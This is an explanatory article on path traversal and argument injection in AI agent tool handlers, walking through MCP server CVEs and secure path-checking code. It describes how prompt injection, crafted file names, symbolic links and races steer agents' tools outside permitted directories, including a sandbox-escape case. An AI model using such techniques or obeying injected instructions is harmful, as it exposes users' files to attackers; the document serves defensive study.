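# Path traversal and argument injection in the tools of AI agents

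## How a model's text becomes a file path or a command argument

Path traversal and argument injection are two faults in software that uses outside text to name a file or start another program. In path traversal, the text leads to a file outside the directory the program should have stayed in. In argument injection, the text becomes part of a command line, and the command parses it as an option although the programmer meant it as data. Both faults are much older than language models and now also occur in the tools of AI agents.

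An agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to call and with what values. The model can only produce text, so when an agent opens a file or runs a search, ordinary code called the tool handler receives a piece of that text and acts on it. The handler's developer has to decide in advance what to do with a string that could be almost anything, and the easiest choice is to use it unchanged.

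Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a coding assistant; it forwards the model's tool calls and may ask the user to approve them. The same faults can occur without MCP, since home-made tools have handlers too, but the MCP specification sets out each step of a call, which makes it easy to see where the model's text becomes a path or an argument.

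### One call to a notes server

For example, a server might keep plain-text notes for several people. Alice's notes are files in `/srv/notes/alice`, which is the allowed directory when the server works for her. Its tools should access nothing outside that directory. The server has three tools: `read_note(name)` returns a note, `save_note(name, text)` writes one, and `search_notes(query)` runs grep, a standard command that prints every line containing a given piece of text.

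The host first asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in plain English and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the parameters the tool takes:

```json
{
  "name": "read_note",
  "description": "Return the text of one of the user's notes",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "name": { "type": "string", "description": "Name of the note" }
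    },
    "required": ["name"]
  }
}
```

The host gives this to the model along with the conversation. Alice asks what was on her shopping list. The model picks `read_note` and writes the arguments as structured data, `{"name": "shopping"}`. Alice never typed that file name. The model inferred it from her question or from a list of notes it had read earlier, and could have written `shopping-list` instead.

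The host then sends the arguments to the server in a `tools/call` message, which a person may or may not see first. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically. The page recommends that a human be able to deny a call and that the user see the inputs before the host sends them, but a host can conform without following either recommendation.

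On the server, the handlers might look like this, with Alice's directory hard-coded for brevity and `run` standing for whatever function starts another program:

```python
def read_note(name):
    return open("/srv/notes/alice/" + name).read()

def search_notes(query):
    return run(["grep", "-r", query], cwd="/srv/notes/alice")
```

The first function puts `shopping` at the end of a path, and the operating system opens `/srv/notes/alice/shopping`. The second passes a query such as `milk` as an argument to grep, which starts in Alice's directory and, because of `-r`, searches every file below it. Neither function checks the value before using it. The result goes back to the host and into the model's context, and the model answers Alice.

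Models pass record identifiers to tools, as well as file names and search terms, and these identifiers can also become file paths or command arguments. Models have had more identifiers to pass since July 2026, when a revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that has to remember something between two calls now returns a handle, a string such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a shopping basket, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument on the next call. If the server stores each basket in a file named after its handle, the handle is also a file name.

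### What the schema leaves open

A program can use the schema above to detect a call that has a number or a list in place of the name. But the type "string" doesn't specify what the value means. In the Model Context Protocol specification, one example tool takes a `location`, a string described as "City name or zip code", and another takes a `query`, a string described as "The SQL query to execute". A place and a small database program therefore have the same type. Only the descriptions distinguish them, and those are prose for the model to read, which no code enforces.

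The specification recommends that a tool's name contain only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, but it has no comparable rule for the values of arguments. Such a rule would hardly be possible, because a legitimate argument may be a whole essay. A server's author can write a narrower pattern into the schema, but must know which strings are safe for the handler behind it. The specification requires servers to "validate all tool inputs" but does not spell out what that involves for a path.

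Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) write in *VIPER-MCP*, which describes a system for finding flaws in MCP servers, that the protocol standardizes the format of a call but does not enforce the conditions under which the call makes sense or the limits of the server's privileges. They add that in practice the agent is implicitly left to construct safe arguments. This is an odd arrangement, since the agent usually can't see the handler's code. The model that wrote `shopping`, for example, had only the phrase "Name of the note" to go on.

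### Where a bad value comes from

A hostile user with an account on the notes server, say Bob, can ask his own agent to read a note and supply a malicious "name" for it. Sun and colleagues assume roughly this kind of attacker, who works only through text that the agent processes and never calls the server's functions directly or tampers with its messages. If the server is on the internet, Bob may not need an agent. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a tutorial from a maker of security-testing software, points out that an MCP server is a web API and accepts requests from any client that can send them. Bob could write the `tools/call` message by hand, bypassing the model and any judgment it might have applied.

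A bad value can also reach the handler when the user is honest, through prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in text that the model reads so that they steer what it does. Alice asks the model to summarize a web page and save the summary as a note, but the page contains an instruction to save it under a particular name. If the model complies, `save_note` receives a file name that the page's author chose. Tool descriptions can also carry such instructions. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study of internet-facing MCP servers, notes that an agent reads descriptions and other server content as trusted context before it generates arguments, and traces several classes of vulnerability to that coupling between natural language and code.

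Sometimes there is no attacker. One of Alice's notes might mention a colleague's list as `../bob/todo`, and the model, asked to look up everything the note refers to, passes the string on. Or Alice might ask for the notes in which she recorded a temperature of -5, and the model sends `-5` as the query. Grep treats a hyphen followed by a number as an option that sets how many neighboring lines to print, so the search fails because it has no pattern.

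A model can recover from an accidental mistake if the tool reports it. A proposal in the Model Context Protocol documentation describes a flight-booking tool whose server rejects a departure date and returns an error that includes the current date. The model then tries again with a future date. The rejected date had the right type, but the server caught the mistake because its author had written a check on what the value meant. If a handler doesn't check a mistaken path and the file exists, it opens the file, the call succeeds, and the model gets no error message to prompt a correction.

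The handler has little basis for telling these cases apart. By design, the Model Context Protocol architecture keeps the full conversation with the host, and a server receives only what it needs for the call. Whether Bob typed `../bob/todo`, someone planted it in a web page or the model copied it from an ordinary note, the server gets the same eleven characters, so the handler's code can judge only the string.

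### Why the tool's permissions matter

A strange file name can do harm because the operating system will usually open the file. It checks the permissions of the server's account, not Alice's, and the notes server needs access to everybody's notes to work.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy: it acts for someone else and uses its own privileges to do something that person had no right to do. The term comes from a story in system architect Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, give the rest of the story. The compiler also updated a billing file that ordinary users had no permission to write to. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging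 output, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission to write there, which the compiler had.

The compiler at Tymshare had two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and a bare file name didn't indicate which one applied. The permission checks themselves worked correctly. `save_note` has the same structure and takes the same kind of parameter. Hardy concluded that systems need capabilities, which are references that carry both a thing's name and the right to use it. Handles in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are not capabilities in this sense. The MCP specification states that where callers log in, "a handle is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization on every call.

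What a misused tool can reach depends on where it runs. Padilla describes local MCP servers as child processes of the host that run under the user's identity and inherit the user's access to the file system. A notes tool on Alice's laptop can therefore open anything Alice can, including her mail and passwords, unless something else restricts it.

### Four faults on the same server

The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of software flaws. Four of its entries matter for the notes server.

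MITRE's *CWE-22* defines path traversal as a weakness in which a program builds a pathname from external input, meant to identify something underneath a restricted directory, but fails to neutralize special elements that make the pathname resolve to a location outside it. On the notes server, the value `../bob/todo` does this. The handler asks for `/srv/notes/alice/../bob/todo`, and because the two dots mean "the directory above", it opens `/srv/notes/bob/todo`. The definition also covers absolute pathnames, which start from the root of the file system and need no dots. MITRE's first example is very similar to the notes server. It is a script that keeps user profiles in one directory and appends whatever user name it receives to the directory's path.

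MITRE's *CWE-59* defines link following as a program's failure to prevent a filename "from identifying a link or shortcut that resolves to an unintended resource". A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another path. Suppose Alice's directory contains a symbolic link called `team` that points to `/srv/notes/shared/team`. Then `read_note("team")` returns a file from outside the allowed directory, although the value has no dots or slashes and looks like any other note name. Inspecting the string would not help, because the result depends on the state of the directory, and somebody must have put the link there beforehand.

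MITRE's *CWE-88* defines argument injection as a failure to "properly delimit the intended arguments, options, or switches" in a command that another component will execute. Sending the value `--version` to `search_notes` is a harmless example. Grep treats it as an option, prints its version number, and searches nothing. The tool still runs the intended program, but that program does something the tool's author did not intend. Alice's `-5` triggered the same fault by accident.

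Command injection, MITRE's *CWE-78*, would be possible if the handler built a single line of text, `grep -r ` followed by the query, and passed it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another, so the query `milk; date` would search for milk and then print today's date. University of Bamberg's *CWE-78* reproduces the formal definition, in which a program constructs a command from externally influenced input without neutralizing the special elements that could modify it. According to the same entry, this can give attackers privileges they do not have if the program is privileged, which is another case of the confused deputy. The handler shown earlier passes its arguments as a list and involves no shell, so grep would look for the literal text "milk; date" and no second program would start.

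The catalogue groups path traversal with link following, as uses of a name that resolves to the wrong thing, and files argument injection under the improper handling of commands. A parameter's type is a poor guide to which fault a tool has. Sun and colleagues found command injection through the path parameter of a file-writing tool in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a computer. The tool's handler inserted the destination path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights. They reasonably do not count tools whose whole purpose is to run commands, because such tools are working as described.

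A check that prevents one of these faults may not prevent the others. In an example from MITRE's entry on argument injection, a script accepts only names made of word characters and hyphens. This prevents path traversal and command injection by excluding slashes and semicolons, but a name that begins with a hyphen still passes the check and reaches the command as an option.

MITRE's entries for path traversal and link following date from 2006, and Hardy's compiler is older. MITRE now also marks path traversal as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning software. Developers have learned to distrust strings from form fields and web addresses. When a model picks the value, the string comes instead from a component of their own system, which may have assembled it from any text it has read.

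## How a file name can lead outside its directory

`read_note` joins the allowed directory and the note's name into one path. The operating system then follows that path to a file, a step called path resolution. A name can lead out of Alice's directory at either step.

### Joining and resolving

Unlike an absolute path, a relative path such as `shopping` means nothing until a program chooses a starting directory for it. The notes server does this by gluing two strings together. Most languages also have a library function for the job, which takes care of the slashes. In Python it looks like this, with the results as comments:

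```python
from pathlib import Path

base = Path("/srv/notes/alice")

base / "shopping"               # /srv/notes/alice/shopping
base / "../bob/todo"            # /srv/notes/alice/../bob/todo
base / "/srv/notes/bob/todo"    # /srv/notes/bob/todo
```

To open `/srv/notes/alice/../bob/todo`, the operating system starts at the root and follows one component at a time. It goes down into `srv`, `notes` and `alice`, back up to `notes` when it reaches `..`, and then down into `bob`, where it finds `todo`. The resulting absolute path, `/srv/notes/bob/todo`, is called the resolved path. Joining the file name to `/srv/notes/alice` therefore doesn't keep the lookup inside that directory, though the developer may have expected it to. Because `..` at the root leads back to the root, someone who doesn't know how deep the allowed directory lies can add more `..` components than necessary and still reach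 the root.

According to Python's *pathlib* documentation, the module in the example collapses single dots and doubled slashes when it joins paths but keeps `..`, because removing it can change which file the path means. Suppose Alice's directory contains a symbolic link called `projects` that points to `/srv/notes/shared/projects`. Read purely as text, `projects/../todo` goes down one directory and back up, so it should be Alice's own `todo`. But the operating system follows the link first, so `..` leads to `/srv/notes/shared`, and the system opens the `todo` there.

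Python has a function for each of these answers. `resolve()` checks the file system and returns the path to the shared file. `normpath()` only edits the text and returns the path to Alice's file. Python's *os.path* documentation warns that this can change the meaning of a path that contains symbolic links. A handler that inspects the `normpath()` result and then opens the original path inspects Alice's file but opens the shared one.

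### An absolute name replaces the directory

The last line of the example has no dots, but Alice's directory is still missing from the result. When a later part of the path is absolute, Python ignores everything before it, as documented.

Python's `os.path.join` deliberately discards the first path when the second is absolute. In *Behaviour of os.path.join*, a post to a Python mailing list, Eryk Sun (2020) compared joining paths to typing one `cd` command after another. Typing `cd /srv/notes/alice` and then `cd /tmp` leads to `/tmp`. This is convenient when the same person chooses both parts, for instance in a program that looks in a default directory unless its user gives a full path. When a model generates the second part, its output can replace the intended directory.

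Several other languages follow Python's rule that an absolute path replaces whatever comes before it. In .NET, Microsoft documents this behavior for the `Combine` method and suggests `Join` as an alternative. In Rust, pushing an absolute path onto an existing one replaces it. Node.js' *path.resolve* works from right to left and stops as soon as it has an absolute path, so it never uses the allowed directory if the last part is absolute. Go's standard joining function instead joins `a/b` and `/c` into `a/b/c`, according to a comparison in pkg.go.dev's *sanejoin*, a small package that gives Go programmers the Python behavior.

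The notes server's original handler doesn't have this problem either. It concatenates strings, so the name `/srv/notes/bob/todo` gives `/srv/notes/alice//srv/notes/bob/todo`, a path inside Alice's directory that almost certainly doesn't exist. A developer who tidies the code by replacing the plus sign with Python's joining function therefore introduces the problem. Even when the first part of the path is kept, `..` can still lead outside the directory. In the same comparison, Go joins `a/b` and `../c` into `a/c`.

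### Backslashes, percent signs and tildes

Some values are harmless on one system, or at one stage of processing, but lead outside the directory on another. Windows accepts both the slash and the backslash as separators between directories, while Linux and other Unix-based systems don't treat the backslash as a separator, according to Microsoft's *Path.Join Method*. So `..\bob\todo` refers to Bob's list on Windows, but on Linux it is the name of a single file in Alice's directory. If a developer checks only for `../` and tests the server on Linux, the check will miss `..\` when Windows users run it.

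Windows paths can begin in more ways. Sun, writing in Python's bug tracker as eryksun (2019), lists six types of path, including network shares and two hybrids. One hybrid has a drive letter but no root, like `D:todo`, and the other has a root but no drive, like `\notes\bob\todo`. In a join, a value with a drive letter replaces everything before it, while a rooted value without one replaces everything except the drive. Pathlib's `is_absolute()` returns false for both hybrids, so a Windows handler could refuse every absolute name and still join `C:\notes\alice` with `\notes\bob\todo`, which gives `C:\notes\bob\todo`.

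Percent-encoding represents characters in web addresses as codes, such as `%2e` for a dot and `%2f` for a slash. The operating system doesn't decode these, so it normally treats `%2e%2e%2fbob%2ftodo` as a literal file name. The name can become a traversal if the handler or a library beneath it decodes it, perhaps because the tool also accepts web-style addresses for files. A check that runs before the decoding finds no dots or slashes, because they appear only afterwards. Decoding once before the check doesn't help if a later component decodes again, since `%252e` becomes `%2e` on the first pass and a dot on the second.

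On the command line, the shell replaces a leading tilde, `~`, with the user's home directory, but functions that open files don't. Python expands it only when a program calls `expanduser()`. Without that call, `~/todo` is a file in a directory literally named `~`. A developer might well add the call, because people refer to files this way. If `expanduser()` runs on the supplied name before the join, it produces an absolute path, which replaces the allowed directory. A test for a leading slash misses the tilde path if it runs before the expansion. If `expanduser()` runs after the join, it does nothing, because it expands a tilde only at the start of a path. On a shared server, `~` expands to the home directory of the server's account, not Alice's.

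The table below shows these cases for the notes server. The handler uses Python's path-joining function and runs on Linux unless a row mentions Windows. Its account's home directory is `/home/notes`.

| Supplied name | Joined path | Resolved path |
|---|---|---|
| `shopping` | `/srv/notes/alice/shopping` | `/srv/notes/alice/shopping` |
| `recipes/../shopping` | `/srv/notes/alice/recipes/../shopping` | `/srv/notes/alice/shopping` |
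| `../bob/todo` | `/srv/notes/alice/../bob/todo` | `/srv/notes/bob/todo` |
| `/srv/notes/bob/todo` | `/srv/notes/bob/todo` | `/srv/notes/bob/todo` |
| `projects/../todo`, with `projects` a link | `/srv/notes/alice/projects/../todo` | `/srv/notes/shared/todo` |
| `..\bob\todo` | `/srv/notes/alice/..\bob\todo` | `/srv/notes/alice/..\bob\todo` |
| `..\bob\todo` on Windows | `C:\notes\alice\..\bob\todo` | `C:\notes\bob\todo` |
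| `%2e%2e%2fbob%2ftodo`, left as it is | `/srv/notes/alice/%2e%2e%2fbob%2ftodo` | `/srv/notes/alice/%2e%2e%2fbob%2ftodo` |
| `%2e%2e%2fbob%2ftodo`, decoded before the join | `/srv/notes/alice/../bob/todo` | `/srv/notes/bob/todo` |
| `~/todo`, left as it is | `/srv/notes/alice/~/todo` | `/srv/notes/alice/~/todo` |
| `~/todo`, expanded before the join | `/home/notes/todo` | `/home/notes/todo` |

Whether a name contains dots is weak evidence of where the path ends up. The name `recipes/../shopping` stays inside Alice's directory despite its dots, and `/srv/notes/bob/todo` leaves the directory without using any.

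### Why deleting the dots fails

A tempting repair is to remove every `../` from the name before using it. In Python this takes one call, and it works on the obvious case:

```python
"../bob/todo".replace("../", "")       # bob/todo
"....//bob/todo".replace("../", "")    # ../bob/todo
```

In the second value, the function removes the `../` in the middle of the run of dots and slashes. This joins the two dots on its left to the slash on its right, forming a new `../`. The function has already passed that point and doesn't check it again, so the new `../` stays in the value.

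Repeating the deletion until nothing changes handles this value, but not absolute names, backslashes on Windows, or a tilde that the handler expands later. It also misses a bare `..` with no slash after it, which would let a tool that lists directories show the parent directory.

Even when the deletion works, it changes which note the name refers to. This is a bigger problem for agents than for most software. For example, `../bob/todo` becomes `bob/todo`. If Alice has a subdirectory called `bob`, `save_note` writes a file there and returns success, and the model tells Alice that it has saved the note she asked for. If `save_note` had returned an error, the model could have tried another name. A handler that rejects a bad name is safer and easier to debug than one that silently edits it.

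### Three faults in the reference Git server

The Model Context Protocol project publishes a set of servers that NIST's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* calls reference implementations. One of them, mcp-server-git, lets an agent work with Git, a program that records the history of a directory of files. A directory with such a history is called a repository. From December 2025 to February 2026, the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained three entries for path traversal in this server. The server's handlers had different gaps, and exploiting them didn't require an unusual encoding.

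Anthropic's official Git MCP server has a `--repository` option that is supposed to restrict it to one repository. Each tool call also contains a `repo_path`, which the model writes. According to *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), an entry in GitLab's database of security advisories, the server did not check that this path lay within the configured one. Cyata, the security company that reported the fault, shows the handler code in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*. The handler passed the path from the call straight to the function that opens a repository, which checked only that a repository existed there.

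The server here didn't join the requested path to a base directory, so a call could reach outside the directory without using `..`. If Alice had started the server for `/home/alice/recipes`, a call that named `/home/alice/diary` would have opened her diary's repository. I don't think this bug is subtle, but a user could easily miss it, since the option existed and the server accepted it without an error.

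Version 2025.12.18 fixes this. It resolves both the configured path and the requested path, following symbolic links, and refuses the call unless the requested path is inside the configured one.

The tool `git_init` creates a new repository, so it couldn't require an existing one. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) describes how it accepted any directory that the server process could access. The other tools checked only that a directory was already a repository, and a single call to `git_init` could turn a directory of private files into one. Cyata showed that the other tools could then read those files. The maintainers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 instead of adding a check, explaining that the server is meant only for existing repositories. Users lost little, and the removal avoided the risk of a faulty check, but for the next three months a call could still name any existing repository.

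The last of the three faults involved the file names passed to `git_add`, which stages files, or marks them for inclusion in the next recorded version. Its schema, which Glama's *git_add* reproduces from the source code, declares `repo_path` as a string and `files` as a list of strings. After December the server compared `repo_path` with the configured repository, but it still didn't check the names in `files`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) traces the fault to GitPython, the library the handler used. The library's `repo.index.add()` accepted relative names that led outside the repository through `../`, whereas the ordinary `git add` command rejects them. A developer who knew the command could easily have assumed that the library did too.

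Version 2026.1.14 fixed this by having the handler call `repo.git.add()`, which runs the real `git add` command, including its boundary check. The names now reach Git as command arguments, so a name that starts with a hyphen needs a separate precaution.

Published accounts of these faults differ on a fixed version number and on severity scores. NIST's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail* gives 2025.12.17 as the fixed version and advises users to upgrade "upon release", so the text probably predates the release. The advisory's 2025.12.18 is safer to rely on. The severity scores differ because they come from two versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. The Hacker News' *Three Flaws in Anthropic MCP Git Server* (2026) lists the `git_init` fault at 8.8 under version 3 and 6.5 under version 4. For the `git_add` fault, GitLab lists 8.1 under version 3.1, and NIST's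 *CVE-2026-27735 Detail* (2026) shows 6.4 under version 4. Version 4 separates harm to the flawed program from harm to the systems around it. These entries put all the harm in the second category, which probably explains much of the gap.

### What reading, overwriting and creating files can lead to

The harm from reading a file outside the directory depends on who receives the text. If Bob asks his own agent for `../alice/diary`, the agent shows him the text and the leak is complete. If a web page has steered Alice's agent into reading the file, the text enters the context of Alice's model, but the page's author still hasn't seen it. To get it, the attacker needs another tool that sends data out, such as one for e-mail or web requests. Cyata makes this distinction for the Git server, whose flaws let an attacker read files into the model's context with "no direct exfiltration".

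The `git_add` fault came closer to supplying that step. GitLab notes that a later commit and push could send the staged file elsewhere, since a push copies recorded versions to another repository, often on a different machine. The file's contents need not pass through the model then, so someone who inspected only the tools' text output might see nothing wrong.

Overwriting a file does damage even when the attacker can't control the new contents. If `save_note` receives `../bob/todo`, it replaces Bob's list with whatever the model wrote. Cyata's researchers found two ways to remove a file without a tool for deleting files. An argument injection flaw in another tool, `git_diff`, could overwrite a file with output that was usually empty, which amounts to deleting it. After `git_init` had turned a directory into a repository, the researchers also made a file disappear from that directory through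 a series of ordinary Git operations. Git kept a copy in its own records, but a program looking for the file in its usual place would not have found it.

Creating a file destroys nothing, but it can let an attacker run commands. Many programs read files from fixed places and run the commands in them. A shell, for example, reads a startup file whenever the user opens a terminal. If a tool can write to such a place and an attacker chooses the text, the attacker's commands run later with the user's permissions, although the tool itself only saves text. Overwriting an existing startup file has the same effect.

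Cyata's researchers executed code through Git's settings, which can name commands for Git to run when it stages a file. They created a repository with `git_init`, changed its settings with a separate file-writing tool, and then staged a file. They had first considered Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain events, but hooks need execute permission and the available tools didn't grant it. A command named in the settings doesn't need that permission, so withholding it from the files an agent writes would not have stopped the researchers.

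The file-writing tool in this sequence worked in a directory where it was allowed to write, so a check that its paths stayed inside that directory would have passed all of them. The danger came from a second tool, which had turned the directory into a repository, where Git looks for commands.

Cyata writes that the flaws work on any configuration "out of the box". That description fits reading and deleting files better than executing code, which also required a way to write files. Cyata argues that most setups had one, either the official Filesystem server or the code editor's own file tools, but acknowledges that some of these routes have since become more restricted. The company sells products for controlling agents and benefits from dramatic headlines, but the advisories independently describe the missing checks. Cyata also advises users to review which servers run together, which no single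 tool's handler can check.

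## How to check that a path stays inside a directory

A containment check tests where a path leads, regardless of how the name is spelled. On the notes server, the handler joins the name to Alice's directory, resolves the resulting path, and refuses the call unless the resolved path is inside `/srv/notes/alice`. This takes only a few lines of code, but they are easy to get wrong, and most of the faults below occurred in software that already had a check.

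### Comparing paths as text

The obvious way to test whether a path lies inside a directory is to see whether it starts with the directory's name:

```python
def inside(path):
    return path.startswith("/srv/notes/alice")

inside("/srv/notes/alice/shopping")    # True
inside("/srv/notes/bob/todo")          # False
inside("/srv/notes/alice2/todo")       # True
```

The last answer is wrong, because `../alice2/todo` leads to `alice2`, a different directory whose name begins with the same letters. Such pairs of names are common, such as `project` and `project-backup`. On a server that names directories after its users, an attacker could create a match deliberately by registering as `al`, which would pass the test for the notes of Alice, Albert and everyone else whose name starts with those two letters.

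The Model Context Protocol project's reference Filesystem server had this error until the maintainers released a fix on July 1, 2025. The server lets an agent read, write and list files, and its user names one or more allowed directories when starting it. Beber, who works for the security company Cymulate, reported the error (CVE-2025-53110) on March 30, 2025, and reproduces the faulty code in *EscapeRoute*. The code normalized the requested path to resolve any `..`, then tested whether the result started with the name of an allowed directory.

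By itself, this fault gave access only to directories whose names began with the allowed directory's name. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) still rates it 9.6 out of 10, based on an assumption of high harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Beber rates it 7.3. The lower score seems more accurate for most users, because the damage depends on whether a directory with a matching name exists and what it contains.

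In Beber's tests, Claude accessed a directory outside its permitted list, then looked at the list again and commented that this might be a "security vulnerability". The server had already carried out the call, so the comment was useful to the researcher but would not have protected the files.

Nine months after the Filesystem fix, the same error appeared in an advisory for Anthropic's TypeScript SDK, a library for calling the company's models. The SDK's memory tool lets a model keep files in a local directory, at paths the model writes. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34451*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the tool compared strings without adding a path separator to the end of the directory's name. The fault affected versions from 0.79.0 up to, but not including, 0.81.0. OSV's *GHSA-5474-4w2j-mq4c* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, describes the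 likely attack, in which prompt injection steers the model into supplying a path to a neighboring directory, which the tool then reads or writes.

Adding the separator fixes the comparison, because `/srv/notes/alice2/todo` doesn't start with `/srv/notes/alice/`. But the new test rejects the allowed directory itself, which a tool that lists files needs to open. It also fails if the configured directory already ends in a slash and the code adds another.

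Splitting both paths at the separators and comparing the parts is safer, because `alice` and `alice2` are then different components. Python's `is_relative_to()` and `os.path.commonpath()` work this way. The similarly named `os.path.commonprefix()` compares characters, so it would again treat `alice2` as inside `alice`. None of these functions accesses the file system, so the code has to resolve the paths first.

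### Symbolic links inside the allowed directory

Comparing paths by component doesn't catch Alice's `team` link, because the link is inside her directory but the shared file it points to is outside.

Some checks fail because they never resolve symbolic links. PT Security's *PT-2026-1881* (2026) describes this fault in another file server for agents, `@sylphxltd/filesystem-mcp`. The server checked the path without resolving links, then read the file with an ordinary Node.js function that follows them automatically. Anyone who could call the tool could use a link already in the allowed directory to read a file outside it.

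A library can leave the same gap. File Browser, a web program for managing files, confines each user with a Go component that adds a base path to every file name. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54094* (2026), this component stops `../` in the text of a path, but the program's handlers still follow symbolic links out of the user's area. Some people without an account could also exploit this through a public link to a shared file. File Browser isn't an agent tool, but a developer writing one in Go could easily choose the same component and assume that the base path also confines symbolic links.

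The Filesystem server did resolve links, and its check still failed. A simplified version of the code, rewritten in Python, shows why:

```python
def validate(path, allowed):
    if not normalize(path).startswith(allowed):
        raise AccessDenied
    try:
        real = realpath(path)                  # follow all links
        if not real.startswith(allowed):
            raise AccessDenied                 # correct so far
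        return real
    except Exception:                          # catches AccessDenied too
        # intended for files that do not exist yet
        if not realpath(parent(path)).startswith(allowed):
            raise AccessDenied
        return path
```

The `except` branch was there because an agent often has to create a file, and `realpath` returns an error for a path that doesn't exist. In that case, the code checked the parent directory instead. But the branch caught every error, including the refusal that the code had raised two lines earlier.

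With the `team` link, the first test passes because the path starts with an allowed directory. `realpath` then returns the path of the shared file, and the second test rightly raises an error. The `except` branch catches the error and checks the link's parent, `/srv/notes/alice`, which is allowed. The function therefore returns the link's path, and the server opens the shared file.

The fault, CVE-2025-53109, was more serious than the prefix error because a link can point anywhere. Beber used it to write a file that macOS runs when the user logs in, and the file opened the calculator at the next login. A handler can avoid this fault by switching to the parent directory only when the operating system reports that the file doesn't exist, and ending the call on any other error.

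Somebody has to put the link in the directory first. Beber's list of the Filesystem server's functions includes reading and writing files and creating and listing directories, but not creating links. In his demonstration, a second user with few privileges created the link, and the server ran for a user with more. The need for another user limits the attack on a personal laptop. But Git repositories and many archive formats can store symbolic links, so a stranger's link may arrive in a project that the user downloads and opens in an agent.

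Beber lists 0.6.3 and 2025.7.1 as the first fixed versions for both faults, whereas OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 for the link fault. Versions 2025.7.1 and 2025.7.01 are the same release, so users can avoid the discrepancy by installing it or a later one.

A correct check will also refuse links that someone created on purpose. Alice may have made `team` so that her notes tool could read the shared file. The tool's developer should let her add `/srv/notes/shared/team` as a second allowed location rather than weaken the check. The permission then comes from the configuration and doesn't depend on whoever last changed the link.

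### Checking one path and opening another

A correct check is useless if the program then opens a different path. The memory tool in Anthropic's Python SDK, written separately from the TypeScript one, had this fault in its asynchronous version, which lets the program do other work while it waits for a disk or a network. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34452* (2026), the tool resolved the model's path and confirmed that it was inside the memory directory, but then returned the unresolved path for the file operation.

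For example, suppose the memory directory is `/home/alice/memory` and contains a link called `today`, which points to a file called `monday` in the same directory. The attack depends on changing the link at the right moment:

| Step | Memory tool | Another process | Target of `today` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolves `today` to `/home/alice/memory/monday` | | `monday` |
| 2 | Accepts the path, which is inside | | `monday` |
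| 3 | | Changes the link | `/home/alice/diary` |
| 4 | Opens `/home/alice/memory/today` and gets the diary | | `/home/alice/diary` |

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The check in step 2 was correct when the tool made it, but out of date by step 4. If the tool had opened the path it had checked, `/home/alice/memory/monday`, changing `today` would have had no effect.

The fault existed only in version 0.86.0, and the maintainers fixed it in 0.87.0. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34452* (2026) confirms that the synchronous tool didn't have it. The two variants did the same job with separate code, and one omitted a detail that the other included. A shared function for checking paths would have made this mistake less likely.

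To exploit the race, an attacker must be able to write to the memory directory while the tool is running. This partly explains the moderate severity score of 5.8, compared with 6.3 for the TypeScript fault, which needs only a well-placed prompt injection. On Alice's own laptop, a process that can change her memory directory can usually read her diary anyway. The race matters more when the tool has permissions that the attacker lacks, for example on a shared server.

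Agents can create that situation on a single laptop. Many of them have one tool that runs commands in a sandbox and another that edits files outside it. Code in the sandbox might have no access to the diary but still be able to change links in the working directory. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect an Edit* (rulestack, 2026) describes this separation in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-88968, let code in the sandbox make the file tool edit something outside the working directory. So the "local attacker" in an advisory can be a script that the agent has just downloaded and run.

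A program can also check one path and use another without any race. In November 2026 the Git project fixed such a flaw in its handling of very long file names, reported in Help Net Security's *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (2026). Git stored the length of the name in a number too small to hold it, so it checked the full name but later wrote the file under a shorter one. An attacker could use this to plant a symbolic link and run code on the computer of someone who copied a repository along with the repositories nested in it. Git now rejects such names before it can shorten them.

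### A check that covers these cases

The pseudocode below resolves both paths, compares them by component and returns the path that it checked:

```python
def checked_path(base, name):
    base = resolve(base)
    wanted = join(base, name)

    if entry_exists(wanted):           # true even for a broken link
        real = resolve(wanted)         # any error ends the call
    else:
        if last_part(wanted) == "..":
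            refuse()
        real = join(resolve(parent(wanted)), last_part(wanted))

    if components(real)[:len(components(base))] != components(base):
        refuse()
    return real                        # the caller opens this path
```

The code needs to resolve the allowed directory too, because its path may contain a link. On macOS, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`. If a user configures `/tmp/notes` and the code resolves only the requested path, it compares `/private/tmp/notes/shopping` with `/tmp/notes` and refuses every legitimate file. Calling `resolve` on the allowed directory as well fixes this without loosening the comparison.

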